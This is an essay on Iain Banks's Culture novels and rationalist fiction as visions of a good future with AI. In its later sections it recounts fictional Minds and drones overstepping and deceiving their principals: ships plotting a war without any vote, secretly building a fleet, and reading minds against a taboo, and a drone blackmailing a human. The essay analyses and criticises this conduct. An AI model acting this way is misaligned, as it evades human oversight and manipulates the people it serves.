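# Iain Banks's Culture novels and rationalist fiction as pictures of a good future with AI

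## The stories, their authors and three ways to use them

The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks described the Culture, a fictional civilisation of humanoids and intelligent machines, in ten science fiction books published between 1987 and 2012. Its people have no money, almost no law and hardly any unmet material need, and machines far cleverer than they are run the ships and artificial worlds where they live. Heads of technology companies and writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often name these books when asked what a good future with such machines would look like. In a smaller body of fiction, most of it free online, a powerful being sets out to make everyone happy, and the result is hard to welcome. The best known of these stories are *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) by the pseudonymous writer Iceman.

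A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Banks called his superintelligences Minds and thought it obvious that they would not take orders. In a 2011 interview, *In conversation with David Conyers*, he said that a human captain commanding a ship's AI would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users want, or what they ought to want. A machine that does what people ask will sometimes act differently from one that does what would be good for them.

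Post-scarcity means that goods are so plentiful that nobody needs to work or pay for them. Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer, where it goes on living. Few Culture citizens choose it, but the whole plot of *Friendship Is Optimal* depends on it. Wireheading means producing pleasure directly in the brain, without the events that usually cause it. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through electrodes in their own brains. Culture citizens can do something similar but milder, using glands that release mood-altering drugs on command.

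A stipulation is something an author assumes without showing how it comes about. For example, in *A few notes on The Culture*, a 1994 essay on how his civilisation works, Banks conceded that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers, but then assumed that they would cooperate.

### Banks and the Culture books

Banks (1954–2013) grew up in Fife and on the Clyde estuary, studied English with philosophy and psychology at Stirling University, and then worked as a hospital porter, an oil platform technician and a law firm clerk. The *Biography* on his official website says he chose these jobs because they left him time to write. His first published novel, *The Wasp Factory* (1984), made his name. From 1987 he alternated between literary fiction as Iain Banks and science fiction as Iain M. Banks. Spufford (2013) noted in *Iain M Banks' Universe* that the literary novels sold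 four or five times as well as the science fiction, so they paid for the Culture books, which were a labour of love.

Banks was openly socialist. In 2003 he cut up his passport and posted it to the prime minister in protest at the Iraq war. In a 2008 interview, *In conversation with Patrick Ward*, he said one could call the Culture communist or socialist, since the state there has largely withered away and people work only because they enjoy it.

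Banks invented the Culture to solve a plot problem. He wrote the first draft of *Use of Weapons* in 1974, when he was 20, and wanted its ruthless and damaged hero, the mercenary Zakalwe, to be working for "the demonstrably good guys", as he put it in Publishers Weekly's *The Broadest of Canvases* (2012). That required a decent society that was willing to hire such a man. Banks gave a second motive in email interviews for Roberts's doctoral thesis (2014). British science fiction of the time struck him as miserable and American science fiction as too right-wing, and he wanted to combine British thoughtfulness with American energy.

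SF Encyclopedia's *Banks, Iain M* lists ten Culture books. The official biography gives the total as nine, presumably leaving out *The State of the Art*, a novella that Banks later expanded into a collection. In the table, Contact is the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, and Special Circumstances is its secret branch for espionage and covert intervention.

| Book | Year | Subject |
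|---|---|---|
| *Consider Phlebas* | 1987 | A mercenary fights against the Culture in its war with the Idirans, and has picked the losing side |
| *The Player of Games* | 1988 | A Culture games-player enters the contest on which a cruel empire rests, and the empire crumbles |
| *The State of the Art* | 1989 | A Contact ship studies Earth in the 1970s |
| *Use of Weapons* | 1990 | Special Circumstances employs Zakalwe in other people's wars |
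| *Excession* | 1996 | Minds argue and plot over an object that none of them understands |
| *Inversions* | 1998 | Two Culture people with opposite views on intervention live on one backward planet |
| *Look to Windward* | 2000 | The Culture faces the consequences of the Idiran war and of an intervention that set off a civil war |
| *Matter* | 2008 | People with simple technology live inside an artificial world under threat |
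| *Surface Detail* | 2010 | Civilisations fight over whether virtual hells may continue to exist |
| *The Hydrogen Sonata* | 2012 | A whole civilisation prepares to leave the material universe |

### LessWrong and rationalist fiction

LessWrong is an online forum for people who want to reason better, and much of its discussion is about AI. Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, founded it in 2009. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* recounts that it grew out of Overcoming Bias, which was then a group blog on errors of judgement and is now the economist Robin Hanson's personal blog.

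The forum soon had its own genre. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Rationalist Fiction*, asked readers for novels that met three conditions. The hero must rely on techniques that other people in the story's world can learn, and must not be a freak of nature. The author must state some of those techniques. The reader must see the hero use them at the moment of decision, rather than hear about them in a triumphant explanation at the end, as in a detective story. Sherlock Holmes fails because nobody can go home and do what he does. Yudkowsky could think of only two authors who passed, A. E. van Vogt and Marc Stiegler. People now use the term "rationalist fiction" more loosely, for stories from or for the LessWrong community in which characters reason explicitly and the world follows fixed rules.

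Yudkowsky went on to write the best-known example himself, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he serialised between 2010 and 2015. It retells J. K. Rowling's story with a hero trained in scientific method, and it brought many readers to LessWrong. His novella *Three Worlds Collide* is about a first meeting with aliens. He says in its foreword that he wrote it to illustrate some points of metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims mean and what could make them true. *Friendship Is Optimal*, which Iceman released in November 2012 after LessWrong members helped edit it, is *My Little Pony* fan fiction about CelestAI, a superintelligence built to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies".

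### Blueprint, thought experiment, warning

People who bring such stories into an argument about real AI may be using them in one of three different ways. The first is as a blueprint, which describes a state of affairs to build and includes parts to copy or a route to follow. Someone who says only that life in the Culture sounds pleasant has expressed a wish rather than offered a blueprint.

A thought experiment fixes certain premises to test a judgement against them. For example, if nobody lacked anything and machines did every necessary job better than people could, would a human life still have a point? Readers can learn something from the answer without believing the premises, which can even be impossible as long as they do not contradict each other.

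A warning shows a path to a bad outcome and the step at which somebody could have left it. The lesson depends on which step that is. Most people who invoke *Frankenstein* take the fatal step to be making the creature, and so read the story as a warning against a line of research. But Mary Shelley's novel can also be read as a warning against neglecting the results of research, if the fatal step is Victor Frankenstein running away from what he has made.

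Which of these a story is depends on whether one is asking what the author intended, what the text contains, or how readers use it. Disputes over Banks tend to confuse these questions, and his case shows why they need separate answers.

Banks was not entirely consistent about what he meant the Culture to be. When Ward asked in 2008 whether it was his vision of what humanity could or should become, he answered "Yes!" and called it his ideal functioning utopia. Three years later he told Conyers that it was "more of a symbol, not a blueprint". The two statements are compatible if he approved of the Culture as a goal but chose not to describe how to reach it. He did say that he had so far resisted the urge to explain how the Culture came to combine such power with such decency. He also wavered on whether humans could achieve something similar. He told Roberts that people would probably have to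 alter their own genes first, and that as a betting man he would side with the cynics. Yet he closed the interview with Ward by predicting that we would get to something like the Culture eventually.

Banks commits himself to less in the books themselves. Seven or eight humanoid species from other planets founded the Culture, and Contact has studied Earth and left it alone. Banks chose this partly so that he wouldn't have to argue that the Culture could develop from us. According to the SF Encyclopedia, only one of the ten books, *The State of the Art*, openly recommends any aspect of the Culture as a model for human behaviour.

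Readers don't always draw the conclusion an author intended. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (2009), written just after *Three Worlds Collide*, one reader reported preferring the outcome that Yudkowsky had meant readers to reject, and added that the story had pushed them further towards it. Evidence about an author's intention can show that such a reader has misunderstood the author, but not that the reader is wrong about the issue itself. Similarly, a plan that somebody draws from Banks against his wishes might still be a good plan.

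### Why a story is not evidence

Yudkowsky objected to treating fiction as evidence before he wrote any of the fiction discussed here, and his objection applies to all three uses. He named the error in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461), and explained it fully in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complained that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first reply was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

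Authors choose events to suit a story, so an event in a story is no sign that it would happen in the world. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who notes that films hardly ever show humankind going extinct suddenly and without a fight, because this would be dull to watch, however likely it might be.

Yudkowsky thinks correcting for such distortions would not be enough, because a forecast spreads probability over many outcomes and a story has to follow one. The author cannot write "I don't know", even when a character is ignorant. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Each detail an author adds also makes the whole story less likely. A scenario with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only about an 11%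 chance of being right in every one.

He then asks what justifies considering a scenario at all, and measures the evidence required in bits. Each bit halves the number of possibilities still open. If *The Matrix* describes one of 2^100 possible futures, it would take 98 bits to narrow the field to four, and only a handful more to make one of the four nearly certain. The figures are illustrative, but almost all the evidence is needed to get a possibility onto the shortlist. Someone who opens the discussion with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has shortlisted that future only because there is a film about it.

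The rest of the essay is about psychology. Yudkowsky says that people do not believe the film, but they remember it and reason as if it had happened on another planet much like ours. He noticed himself doing this when someone cited a character of the novelist Vernor Vinge as evidence that linking brains to computers would not raise intelligence much. He objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's medical history. Some of this part relies on laboratory studies of priming, the effect of a brief cue on later judgements. Several well-known results in that field have since failed to replicate, but the logical part of the essay does not depend on them.

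The argument also applies to pleasant stories, so the Culture is no more evidence that superintelligent machines would be kind than *The Terminator* is that they would attack us. The novels aren't a representative sample of life in the Culture, either. Banks told Conyers that most of its trillions of people are having a wonderful time, but that this would be boring to write and read about, so he set his plots at the edges, where things explode.

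A novelist can make anything work by writing that it does. This is most serious when a story is used as a blueprint, because anyone who proposes to build something needs grounds for thinking it would work. It is less serious for a warning, though there must still be reasons from outside the story to think that people might really take the dangerous path. It hardly matters for a thought experiment, which makes no claim about what is likely.

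### What a story can still do

The programmer Wei Dai replied to Yudkowsky in *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* (2010). He pointed out that a perfect reasoner would already have considered every hypothesis and could learn only from evidence. People have limited time and imagination, so they often overlook hypotheses, which fiction can supply. Readers should then give such a hypothesis the same probability it deserved before they read the story.

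One commenter objected that in a sane world serious analysis would do this job, and contrasted *The Terminator* with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. The contrast is fair, although the paperclip maximiser is itself a very short story without characters. Another commenter compared fiction to thought experiments in physics, which show what a theory implies even though nobody builds the apparatus.

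Yudkowsky makes a larger claim for stories on moral questions. In *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* he argues that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* was a valid argument against slavery as well as an effective one, because part of human morality is reacting to another's suffering, and the novel let readers do that. He adds that abstract argument is easier to abuse than a story. Anyone can write "slavery is good for the slave", but a believable story in which that is true would be much harder to write, because readers notice when characters do not behave like real people. He does not withdraw the earlier essay, and repeats that no story can be a rational projection of the future.

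Yudkowsky wrote the essay in answer to doubts that Hanson and others had raised about *Three Worlds Collide*. Hanson had argued that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, so a skilled writer can change them merely by choosing which dilemmas to present and in what order. He saw no reason to think that Yudkowsky's choices led to better beliefs than any other novelist's. Yudkowsky replied that he had published the explicit arguments beforehand and had put the opposing case in the story as strongly as he could. Hanson answered that arguments made elsewhere were no reason for readers to be less wary, and that it is harder to slip something past them in academic philosophy. One reader of the essay agreed that the story argued the opposing case fairly, but thought Yudkowsky had treated its two endings unequally. The ending he favoured ran to two eventful instalments, while the other was a single,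 rather flat account of how miserable everyone was.

Vividness also distorts a reader's sense of scale, as Yudkowsky's own example shows. His readers had been debating whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Stuart Armstrong, arguing that the torture was worse, posted a short story about the victim. Yudkowsky replied that the proper answer would be an equally unimaginable number of stories about dust specks, and tried to send a message that repeated "DUST SPECK" for a thousand lines, but the mailing list's software blocked it. A story can make a reader feel what happens to one person, but it has no comparable way to convey how many people there are, such as the thirty trillion in Banks's Culture.

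## How the Culture is supposed to work

The novels show life in the Culture but seldom explain it. Banks explained it in *A few notes on The Culture*, which his friend and fellow novelist Ken MacLeod posted for him on 10 August 1994 on Usenet, an early network of internet discussion groups. Banks began by reminding readers that the Culture exists only in his mind and theirs, then argued seriously that people living in space would tend towards something like it.

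### Why space should favour anarchy

Banks thinks states and companies are powerful on a planet because they control territory. A rebellious town cannot move, so an army can surround it and wait. A ship or an artificial world in space has to produce all or nearly all of its own air, food and power, and may be able to move. Its inhabitants therefore have little need of whoever claims to rule them. The ruler could easily destroy them by making a hole in the hull, but would then lose everything they produce.

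This shows that conquering habitats would be hard, but not that ruling them would be impossible. Rulers seldom need to destroy people to make them obey. A company could control a habitat's spare parts, or install a shutoff switch for its air supply before the settlers moved in. Banks's founding habitats weren't fully self-sufficient either. They formed an alliance because they needed each other's support to stay independent, and that need would give each some power over the others.

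Banks nevertheless concludes that states and companies would lose control. He considers that a ruler might destroy one habitat to frighten the rest, but answers that repression creates more rebels. If a government kills a hundred of them, he says, there will be two or three hundred by the end of the day. He makes an exception for the most dedicated tyrannies, but these are the governments most likely to destroy a habitat. Banks admits that this is the point in the Culture's history where it is easiest to argue that things would turn out differently, and he supposes that the rulers had won such struggles before. His last defence is that rulers have to win every time, while the rebels need to win only once. But if a free habitat can fall to a new tyrant or produce one of its own, the rebels have to keep winning too.

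Banks then argues that living in a habitat would, over generations, change how people treat property, because everyone there depends on the same machinery and on each other. He sums up the result as "socialism within, anarchy without", and says it would come about in the long run whatever economic system the settlers started with. This is his boldest claim and the one he supports least. Shared danger encourages people to obey orders as well as to pool what they have. A submarine's crew depend on each other about as much as people can, and they still take orders from a captain. Whoever controls the air in a sealed habitat has more power over the other inhabitants than a landlord has over tenants.

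It is also hard to tell how much of the Culture's freedom comes from living in space. In Banks's history, the Culture developed AI around the time it left its planets, and most of the institutions he describes depend on AI.

### An economy without money

Banks believed that a planned economy could be more productive than a market and morally better, an opinion he knew was unfashionable in 1994. He compared the market to evolution, which tries everything and keeps what works. He objected that such a process is blind and cannot distinguish unused matter from conscious beings in prolonged misery, while intelligent planners can look ahead and choose their goals. He thought real planned economies had always lacked constant participation by ordinary citizens in setting the goals and designing the plans.

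This diagnosis leaves out the best-known objection to planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people, and that market prices make use of it without anyone having to collect it. Banks's novels contain a planner that could collect it by asking people what they want. *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, quotes a passage from *Look to Windward* about the Mind that runs an artificial world. The Mind deals with the inhabitants through millions of humanlike bodies, called avatars, and could in theory talk to every inhabitant at once while running everything else.

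People in the Culture have a saying that money is a sign of poverty. In an interview that Norman quotes, Banks explained that money is a way of rationing, so a chequebook is a ration book, which nobody needs if there is enough of everything.

Nobody needs a job, either. Banks claims that machines well below the level of consciousness could do any necessary work. The Culture's AIs would see a factory computer that would astonish us as a glorified calculator, no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree. Some factories and repairs need intelligent supervision, but this is light and interesting enough for people and conscious machines to enjoy. Since people hate to feel useless as well as exploited, the Culture can adjust the amount of supervision to match how many want to do it, so some jobs exist because people want them.

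A few things remain scarce. Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games*, owns a rusting cannon that a former lover made for him, and Norman points out that a perfect copy would not satisfy him. Places are scarce too, because two groups can want the same valley for different purposes.

### Orbitals and ships

A fraction of one per cent of the Culture's people live on planets. Others live on ships or in hollowed-out asteroids, but most live on Orbitals, which are rings about three million kilometres across that orbit a star and have land and sea on their inner surface. Banks admitted to stealing the idea from Larry Niven's *Ringworld* (1970), in which a far larger ring has the star at its centre. An Orbital rotates about once a day, which gives its inhabitants day and night and simulates gravity. The physics is roughly right, since a ring of that size turning once every 24 hours would produce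 about four-fifths of Earth's gravity, and one 3.7 million kilometres across would produce all of it.

An Orbital is usually at least a thousand kilometres wide, with walls about 500 kilometres high along its edges, and has about twenty times the surface area of Earth. Banks reckoned that one Orbital could eventually hold 50 billion people, and that the matter in one Earth would make 1,500 of them, with room for 75 trillion people, more than twice the Culture's population. The Culture would use comets and asteroids and never take a planet apart, and an ordinary solar system nearly always has enough of them for at least one Orbital. Banks conceded that no material we can realistically imagine could take the strain, and that atomic bonds might be too weak for such structures to be possible.

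The largest ships, called General Systems Vehicles, are kilometres long and carry millions of people. Each holds everything the Culture knows and could rebuild the whole civilisation if the rest were lost. The Culture therefore needs no capital or home planet, and an enemy or usurper has no centre to capture.

### Bodies and lifespans

Nearly all citizens carry altered genes in every cell. They have no inherited diseases, can switch off pain, and recover fully from wounds that would kill or maim us. The drugs their glands produce cause no addiction or unpleasant side effects. In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh uses Sharp Blue to help him play, and in *Matter*, a Special Circumstances agent uses quickcalm to put off her distress until she is out of danger.

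People can also change sex over about a year, either by repeating a mental code in a trance or by wanting it for long enough. By custom everyone gives birth to one child, which would keep each generation the same size as the last, although the population does grow slowly. Citizens mature at about the normal rate, spend about three hundred years with the bodies of people in their mid-twenties, then age and die at between 350 and 400. They think death gives shape to life. But nothing in the Culture is compulsory, and some people choose biological immortality or go into storage, to wake in a century or when something interesting happens.

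Banks admits that this is partly wish-fulfilment, but argues that the glands and the sex changes also help to correct society's faults. If people of one sex had better lives, more and more citizens would change to that sex, and pressure for change would build until the sexes were treated equally and equal in number. If most people chose to spend their time drugged, society would know that something was wrong with reality and would try to improve it.

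In both cases, people's free choices reveal a problem without solving it. As people left the worse-treated sex, those who remained would have fewer votes. A population that is drugged most of the time would struggle to reform anything. Banks seems to have noticed this, since he says only that "one would hope" society would act.

### Order without law

The Culture has no laws and relies on manners. When people behave badly, others stop speaking to them, stop inviting them to parties, and publish sarcastic anonymous articles about them on the information network. People have little reason to steal because anyone can have almost anything. Murder is the worst offence. A murderer is offered treatment and assigned a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. Banks mentions milder versions of this response for people who are violent but haven't killed anyone.

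Citizens who crave power can play elaborate games, some of which occupy entire Orbitals. They can have their own starships, but Contact may follow them and stop them from setting themselves up as gods on less advanced planets. They can also leave for a civilisation that suits them better, if they give up the Culture's technology.

Social exclusion works best among people who know each other and have to keep living together. It should work less well on a world of 50 billion people, where anyone unpopular can easily move away. A slap-drone is a life sentence, even if the Culture doesn't call it one. Banks's essay does not explain who decides guilt or how someone could challenge the decision.

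The novels suggest that the Culture can do without police and courts because it has surveillance that no citizen controls. Norman, citing *Consider Phlebas* and *Surface Detail*, points out that the Minds can see everything that happens in the Culture's habitats. They also use this power to rescue people from accidents. A murder doesn't need a detective if a Mind watched it happen, and nobody asks for a trial if everyone trusts the Mind.

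### Votes

Anyone may propose a vote on any issue at any time, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. When an issue concerns only part of a habitat, everyone who can reasonably claim to be affected may vote. On an Orbital, the AI at the centre, called the Hub and often a Mind, usually carries out the decision. Humans take turns as go-betweens but have little executive power. Banks says that one of the few rules the Culture follows strictly is that the more people want power, the less of it they should have.

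Norman recounts a comic example from *Look to Windward*. On the Orbital Masaq', Bregan Latrey wants to run cable cars across a wilderness. The Hub refuses to build them, because the area was meant to stay wild, but gives him the manufacturing capacity to do it himself with volunteers. Opponents who call themselves the Preservationeers start undoing his work. Many votes follow, including votes on who should be allowed to vote, and the electorate eventually expands to the whole Orbital. Latrey wins permission to finish, provided he does not do the same anywhere else.

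Citizens vote on larger matters too. Before the Culture went to war with the Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority that opposed the war declared itself neutral and split off, and parts of it never rejoined. Few real states would let the losing side leave with its territory during a crisis.

Votes count for less on ships. Banks says even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. Voters on an Orbital also rely on a machine, the Hub, to carry out their decisions, and he describes no procedure for dealing with a Hub that refuses.

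Norman concludes that the Minds do most of what a state does, including providing health care and defence and settling disputes. Citizens hardly notice, because these services are part of their surroundings and nobody pays tax for them.

### What the Minds do, and why they keep people

A Hub runs or helps to run its Orbital's transport, factories, maintenance and communications, and serves as its library and traffic controller. A ship's Mind is to the ship what a brain is to a body, and it needs no crew. Banks describes the humans on board as somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites.

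In *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, Fetlińska (2018) gives examples from *Excession* of how fast the machines think. In less than two seconds a drone, one of the Culture's lesser AIs, checks all its systems, scans its surroundings and reflects at some length on its situation. Minds, which are far more capable than drones, spend their free time imagining universes with different physical laws and playing in them, a pastime they call Infinite Fun.

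Minds put up with people partly because it takes very little of their attention and partly because they enjoy it. Fetlińska quotes a ship in *Excession* that had a duty to get to know its passengers and became fascinated by them. It also gossips with other ships about how former passengers' relationships and careers turned out. She argues that Minds look after people because they have emotions similar to ours and share our love of stories.

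In a more general argument, Banks imagines a machine that copies itself until it has used up the universe, and asks what the point would be. He says interest comes from the unknown, so "any self-respecting AI" would hate a universe that was uniform and fully understood. This is in effect an answer to the paperclip maximiser, almost a decade before Bostrom described it in print. But it works only for an AI that already values novelty. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to avoid a dull universe. Being interested in people is also different from being kind to them, since a curious Mind might find them more interesting during a famine.

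### How Minds restrain one another

Minds have no laws to obey, so each is restrained mainly by what the others think of it. In *Excession*, for example, the Culture regards thoughts and memories as practically the only private property, and even thinking about reading another person's mind is extremely bad manners. Minds could easily read people's minds, but according to Norman, Banks told *Wired* that only one ship had ever done so.

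That ship, the *Grey Area*, reads minds to uncover evidence of genocide, and torments one old perpetrator with nightmares of his victims' suffering until he dies. The other ships call it *Meatfucker* and shun it. But they do not take away its engines or its ability to read minds, and some are willing to use it to carry a passenger.

The taboo therefore keeps almost every Mind from doing something easy and often useful, but it does not stop the one that is prepared to be disliked. Shunning is a serious penalty for Minds because they are sociable. Fetlińska notes that ships sometimes travel close together just to talk, although this is an inefficient way to communicate. Shunning would have no effect on a Mind that cared nothing for company, so such a Mind would be more dangerous.

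The main plot of *Excession* is a harder test. Without any vote, Minds from an informal group called the Interesting Times Gang trick the Affront, a cruel and warlike species, into seizing some Culture warships, to give the Culture an excuse for war. Another ship, the *Sleeper Service*, confronts the stolen warships with an enormous fleet it has built in secret. A Mind does defeat the plot, but by having more weapons, and human citizens have almost no say. It is also worrying that a single ship could build such a fleet without most of the others finding out.

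### How a Mind gets its character

The arrangement depends on nearly all Minds being decent to begin with. According to Banks, other AIs have designed them for almost all of the Culture's history, within very broad limits. A new AI should want to live, to have experiences and to understand things, and should enjoy existing and thinking. The few that develop personality problems can choose to cooperate in their own redesign, accept a more limited role or go into supervised exile. In *The Player of Games*, the drone Mawhrin-Skel is supposedly one of these misfits, built for Special Circumstances and then rejected because of the character it developed.

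Banks's list omits kindness, but *Look to Windward* discusses it in a short history of AI that Fetlińska quotes. In that history, AIs inherit something of the character of the species that made them. Their makers have good reason to want this, because it would be foolish to create a superior being that loathed them. Some civilisations tried to make AIs with none of their own morality or values. These "perfect" AIs almost immediately left the material universe, a step known in the novels as Subliming. Banks told Roberts that Subliming meant passing into a state of pure energy and was ultimately selfish. The Culture has put it off to make the physical universe a better place. Its Minds are deliberately imperfect, because perfect ones would leave.

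Banks doesn't offer a method of alignment. He describes the character a Mind should have, but not how to produce it, how to tell whether a machine has it or is only pretending, or how to preserve it while machines design their own successors for thousands of years. He also avoids the worry about powerful machines with no attachment to their makers, because in these books all such machines, the perfect AIs, go away and leave everyone in peace.

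The idea that AIs take after their makers isn't much comfort either, given Banks's doubts about human beings. He told Roberts that we would have to develop AIs and "let them be themselves", and that it was too early to gain much from debating what they would be like.

### What Banks stipulates

Culture ships draw their power from the Energy Grid, which lies between our universe and its neighbours. Banks admitted that he had made the Grid up and had no idea what it was. Norman thinks the Grid also accounts for the Culture's material wealth, since Minds can turn its energy into matter, but Banks says even the Culture prefers to collect matter that already exists. Either way, energy is so plentiful that nobody has to keep track of how much they use.

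The table lists this and the other main stipulations, with what would probably happen if each were false.

| Stipulation | If it were false |
|---|---|
| Energy and materials cost almost nothing | People would have to ration them, with money or in some other way |
| Machines without consciousness can do all the drudgery | People would have to do it, or machines that might resent it |
| AIs agree to help their makers, and stay kind through every redesign | Citizens would have no means of compelling them |
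| No Mind or group of Minds seizes power | Votes would count only when the rulers agreed with the result |
| The first habitats win their freedom and find the galaxy fairly quiet | Their old rulers or stronger neighbours might have absorbed them |

Banks told Roberts that an idealistic utopia needs post-scarcity, while a practical one is any society run for everyone's benefit with whatever it has. He thought that even hunter-gatherers could have a practical utopia. A poorer Culture, without abundant energy, might therefore still be a good place to live. But it could not survive if the Minds stopped wanting to run it for everyone's benefit, because they control the air, the factories and the weapons.

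## What the Culture does to other societies

The Culture often changes how the other peoples of Banks's galaxy live, usually without telling them. They have no vote in the Culture, whose own citizens can call a vote or leave if they dislike how the Minds run it.

Contact handles most of the Culture's dealings with other societies. Special Circumstances handles those that would require the Culture to break its own principles, and its agents bribe, blackmail, spy and fight. Banks gave the Culture the rule "when in doubt, intervene," which Norman quotes from an interview. It is the opposite of the Prime Directive in *Star Trek*, which forbids the heroes to interfere with less advanced peoples.

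### The urge not to feel useless

The Culture doesn't need land, labour or raw materials from other societies. In an appendix to *Consider Phlebas*, Banks writes that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within itself was "the urge not to feel useless", which its people and machines share. Helping others was its only justification for a life of pleasure at home. In his 1994 essay, Banks says that people who did nothing but enjoy themselves would find life slightly empty, so they need Contact's good works to feel "vicariously useful". Their education keeps reminding them that others, no less worthy, are still suffering. Without such reminders, he thought, the Culture would become terminally decadent.

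Banks told Roberts that the Culture at its worst is like the lady of the manor taking bread and sweetmeats to the villagers. He thought this was better than nothing. He also pointed out that the lady's husband may have helped make the villagers poor, whereas the Culture did not cause the misery it tries to relieve.

The critic Alan Jacobs finds it disturbing that the Culture's citizens seem to need other people's suffering to give their own lives meaning. The sociologist Werner Binder reports this objection in *A Liberal Order Beyond Earth* (2020) and answers that such a need is hard to avoid, because strong meanings always depend on a contrast. But an organisation that exists partly to make its members feel useful has a motive to find people who need help, and to believe afterwards that it helped them.

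### The war with the Idirans

Because of this need, the Culture fought the largest war in its history, against the Idirans, who were conquering other species to bring them under the eye of their God. The Idirans did not threaten the Culture's survival, since its ships and even its Orbitals could have moved out of the way. Binder quotes Banks's explanation that standing aside would have meant "the loss of its purpose and that clarity of conscience".

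*Consider Phlebas* follows Horza, who fights for the Idirans and belongs to a dwindling species that can take on other people's appearance. He doesn't share the Idirans' religion, but he would rather see fallible living creatures win than a society ruled by machines. The Idirans send him to a dead planet to capture a Mind that has hidden there, and Perosteck Balveda, a Special Circumstances agent, tries to stop him. Idiran soldiers reach the planet before him and refuse to believe he is on their side. Almost everyone, including Horza, dies in the fighting, and the Culture gets its Mind back.

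None of this affects the outcome of the war. Banks records in the appendices that the war lasted 48 years and killed 851.4 billion, about a hundred times the present population of Earth. Horza's species did not survive it. The Culture won, but Norman points out that it did not absorb the losers. Only a few Idirans joined the Culture. Many went into exile or founded independent, nominally unarmed habitats, which the Culture monitored.

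### An empire that depends on a game

*The Player of Games* comes closest to describing a success. Azad is the name of both an empire and its central game. The game is so elaborate that Azadians believe skill at it shows fitness to govern, so the results of a great tournament decide who gets which post, and the winner becomes emperor. In practice, one of the three sexes rules and exploits the other two. Some players stake parts of their bodies on the game.

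Contact could defeat the empire in a war but would then have to occupy it, so it decides to discredit the game instead. It chooses Gurgeh, a famous, bored player who is reluctant to spend years away from home. The drone Mawhrin-Skel records him trying to cheat in a match and uses the recording to blackmail him into going.

Contact lets Gurgeh think he is a diplomatic novelty who will soon be knocked out. Another drone, Flere-Imsaho, strengthens his resolve by showing him the capital's slums and the secret channels on which the rulers watch torture. He reaches the final against the emperor, Nicosar, and realises that each of them is playing in the style of his own civilisation. When Nicosar sees that he is losing, he has his guards massacre the spectators and tries to kill Gurgeh. The drone deflects the shot and Nicosar dies, and the empire soon collapses. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company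 Anthropic, has cited the contest in an argument about real societies.

Flere-Imsaho then explains that Special Circumstances had planned for Gurgeh to bring the empire down. On the last page it reveals to readers that it was also Mawhrin-Skel. Gurgeh never learns that his blackmailer had been working for Special Circumstances all along.

Few people die in this intervention by the standards of the series. But Banks says little about what happens to ordinary Azadians after their government falls, so readers have to judge the intervention by what it destroyed. David Farnell, a critic Norman discusses, calls the intervention "preemptive regime change".

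### The man who does the dirty work

Special Circumstances also hires outsiders. In *Use of Weapons*, the agent Diziet Sma tracks down the mercenary Zakalwe for another job. A group of star systems is close to war, and the Culture wants the retired politician Tsoldrin Beychae to come back and help keep the peace. Zakalwe once worked with Beychae and may be able to persuade him. In return, Zakalwe wants to know where to find a woman called Livueta.

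The factions disagree about whether to remodel planets so people can live on them and whether machines can be conscious. The Culture has firm views on both questions, so it is not a neutral peacemaker in this conflict.

In a passage that Binder quotes, Sma defends her profession by saying that Special Circumstances deals in "the moral equivalent of black holes", where the usual rules of right and wrong break down. She answers the charge that this is a good excuse for bad behaviour by saying that at least her people need an excuse. The comparison flatters them, because the laws of physics break down in a black hole regardless of anyone's choice, while Special Circumstances decides for itself when the usual moral rules stop applying.

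Zakalwe has also tried intervening on his own. He gave an ageing dictator a treatment that restored his youth, on condition that the dictator govern less cruelly. Early in the novel, Zakalwe returns to kill him for breaking the bargain.

Half the chapters go backwards through Zakalwe's earlier wars towards a crime he cannot bear to remember. Livueta finally tells Sma that "Zakalwe" is really Elethiomel, who grew up with Livueta, her sister and her brother, and later fought against them in a civil war. He killed the sister, made a chair from her bones and sent it to the brother, the real Zakalwe, who shot himself. Special Circumstances values Elethiomel because he can turn anything into a weapon, as he did with the sister's body. Sma had used him for years without knowing who he was or what he had done.

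### Five billion dead

Before the main events of *Look to Windward*, the Culture secretly helped Chelgrian politicians who wanted to end their society's rigid caste system. The reformers gained power, but a civil war followed and killed about five billion people.

The Chelgrian heaven is real, because part of the species has Sublimed and looks after the minds of the dead. The Sublimed Chelgrians say that those who died in the war may not enter until an equal number of their enemies have died. Quilan, a soldier whose wife was killed in the war, therefore travels to Masaq' Orbital, officially to persuade an exiled composer to come home. His real mission is to destroy the Hub, which would kill about five billion of the Orbital's 50 billion inhabitants. His superiors have hidden the plan from him, and he remembers it only in stages after he arrives.

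The Hub discovers the plot in time. Its Mind once controlled a warship in the Idiran war and destroyed Orbitals that still had people on them. It has already decided to die when light reaches Masaq' from a star that the Idirans blew up 800 years earlier. Quilan also wants to die, and they die together. Nobody else on the Orbital is harmed.

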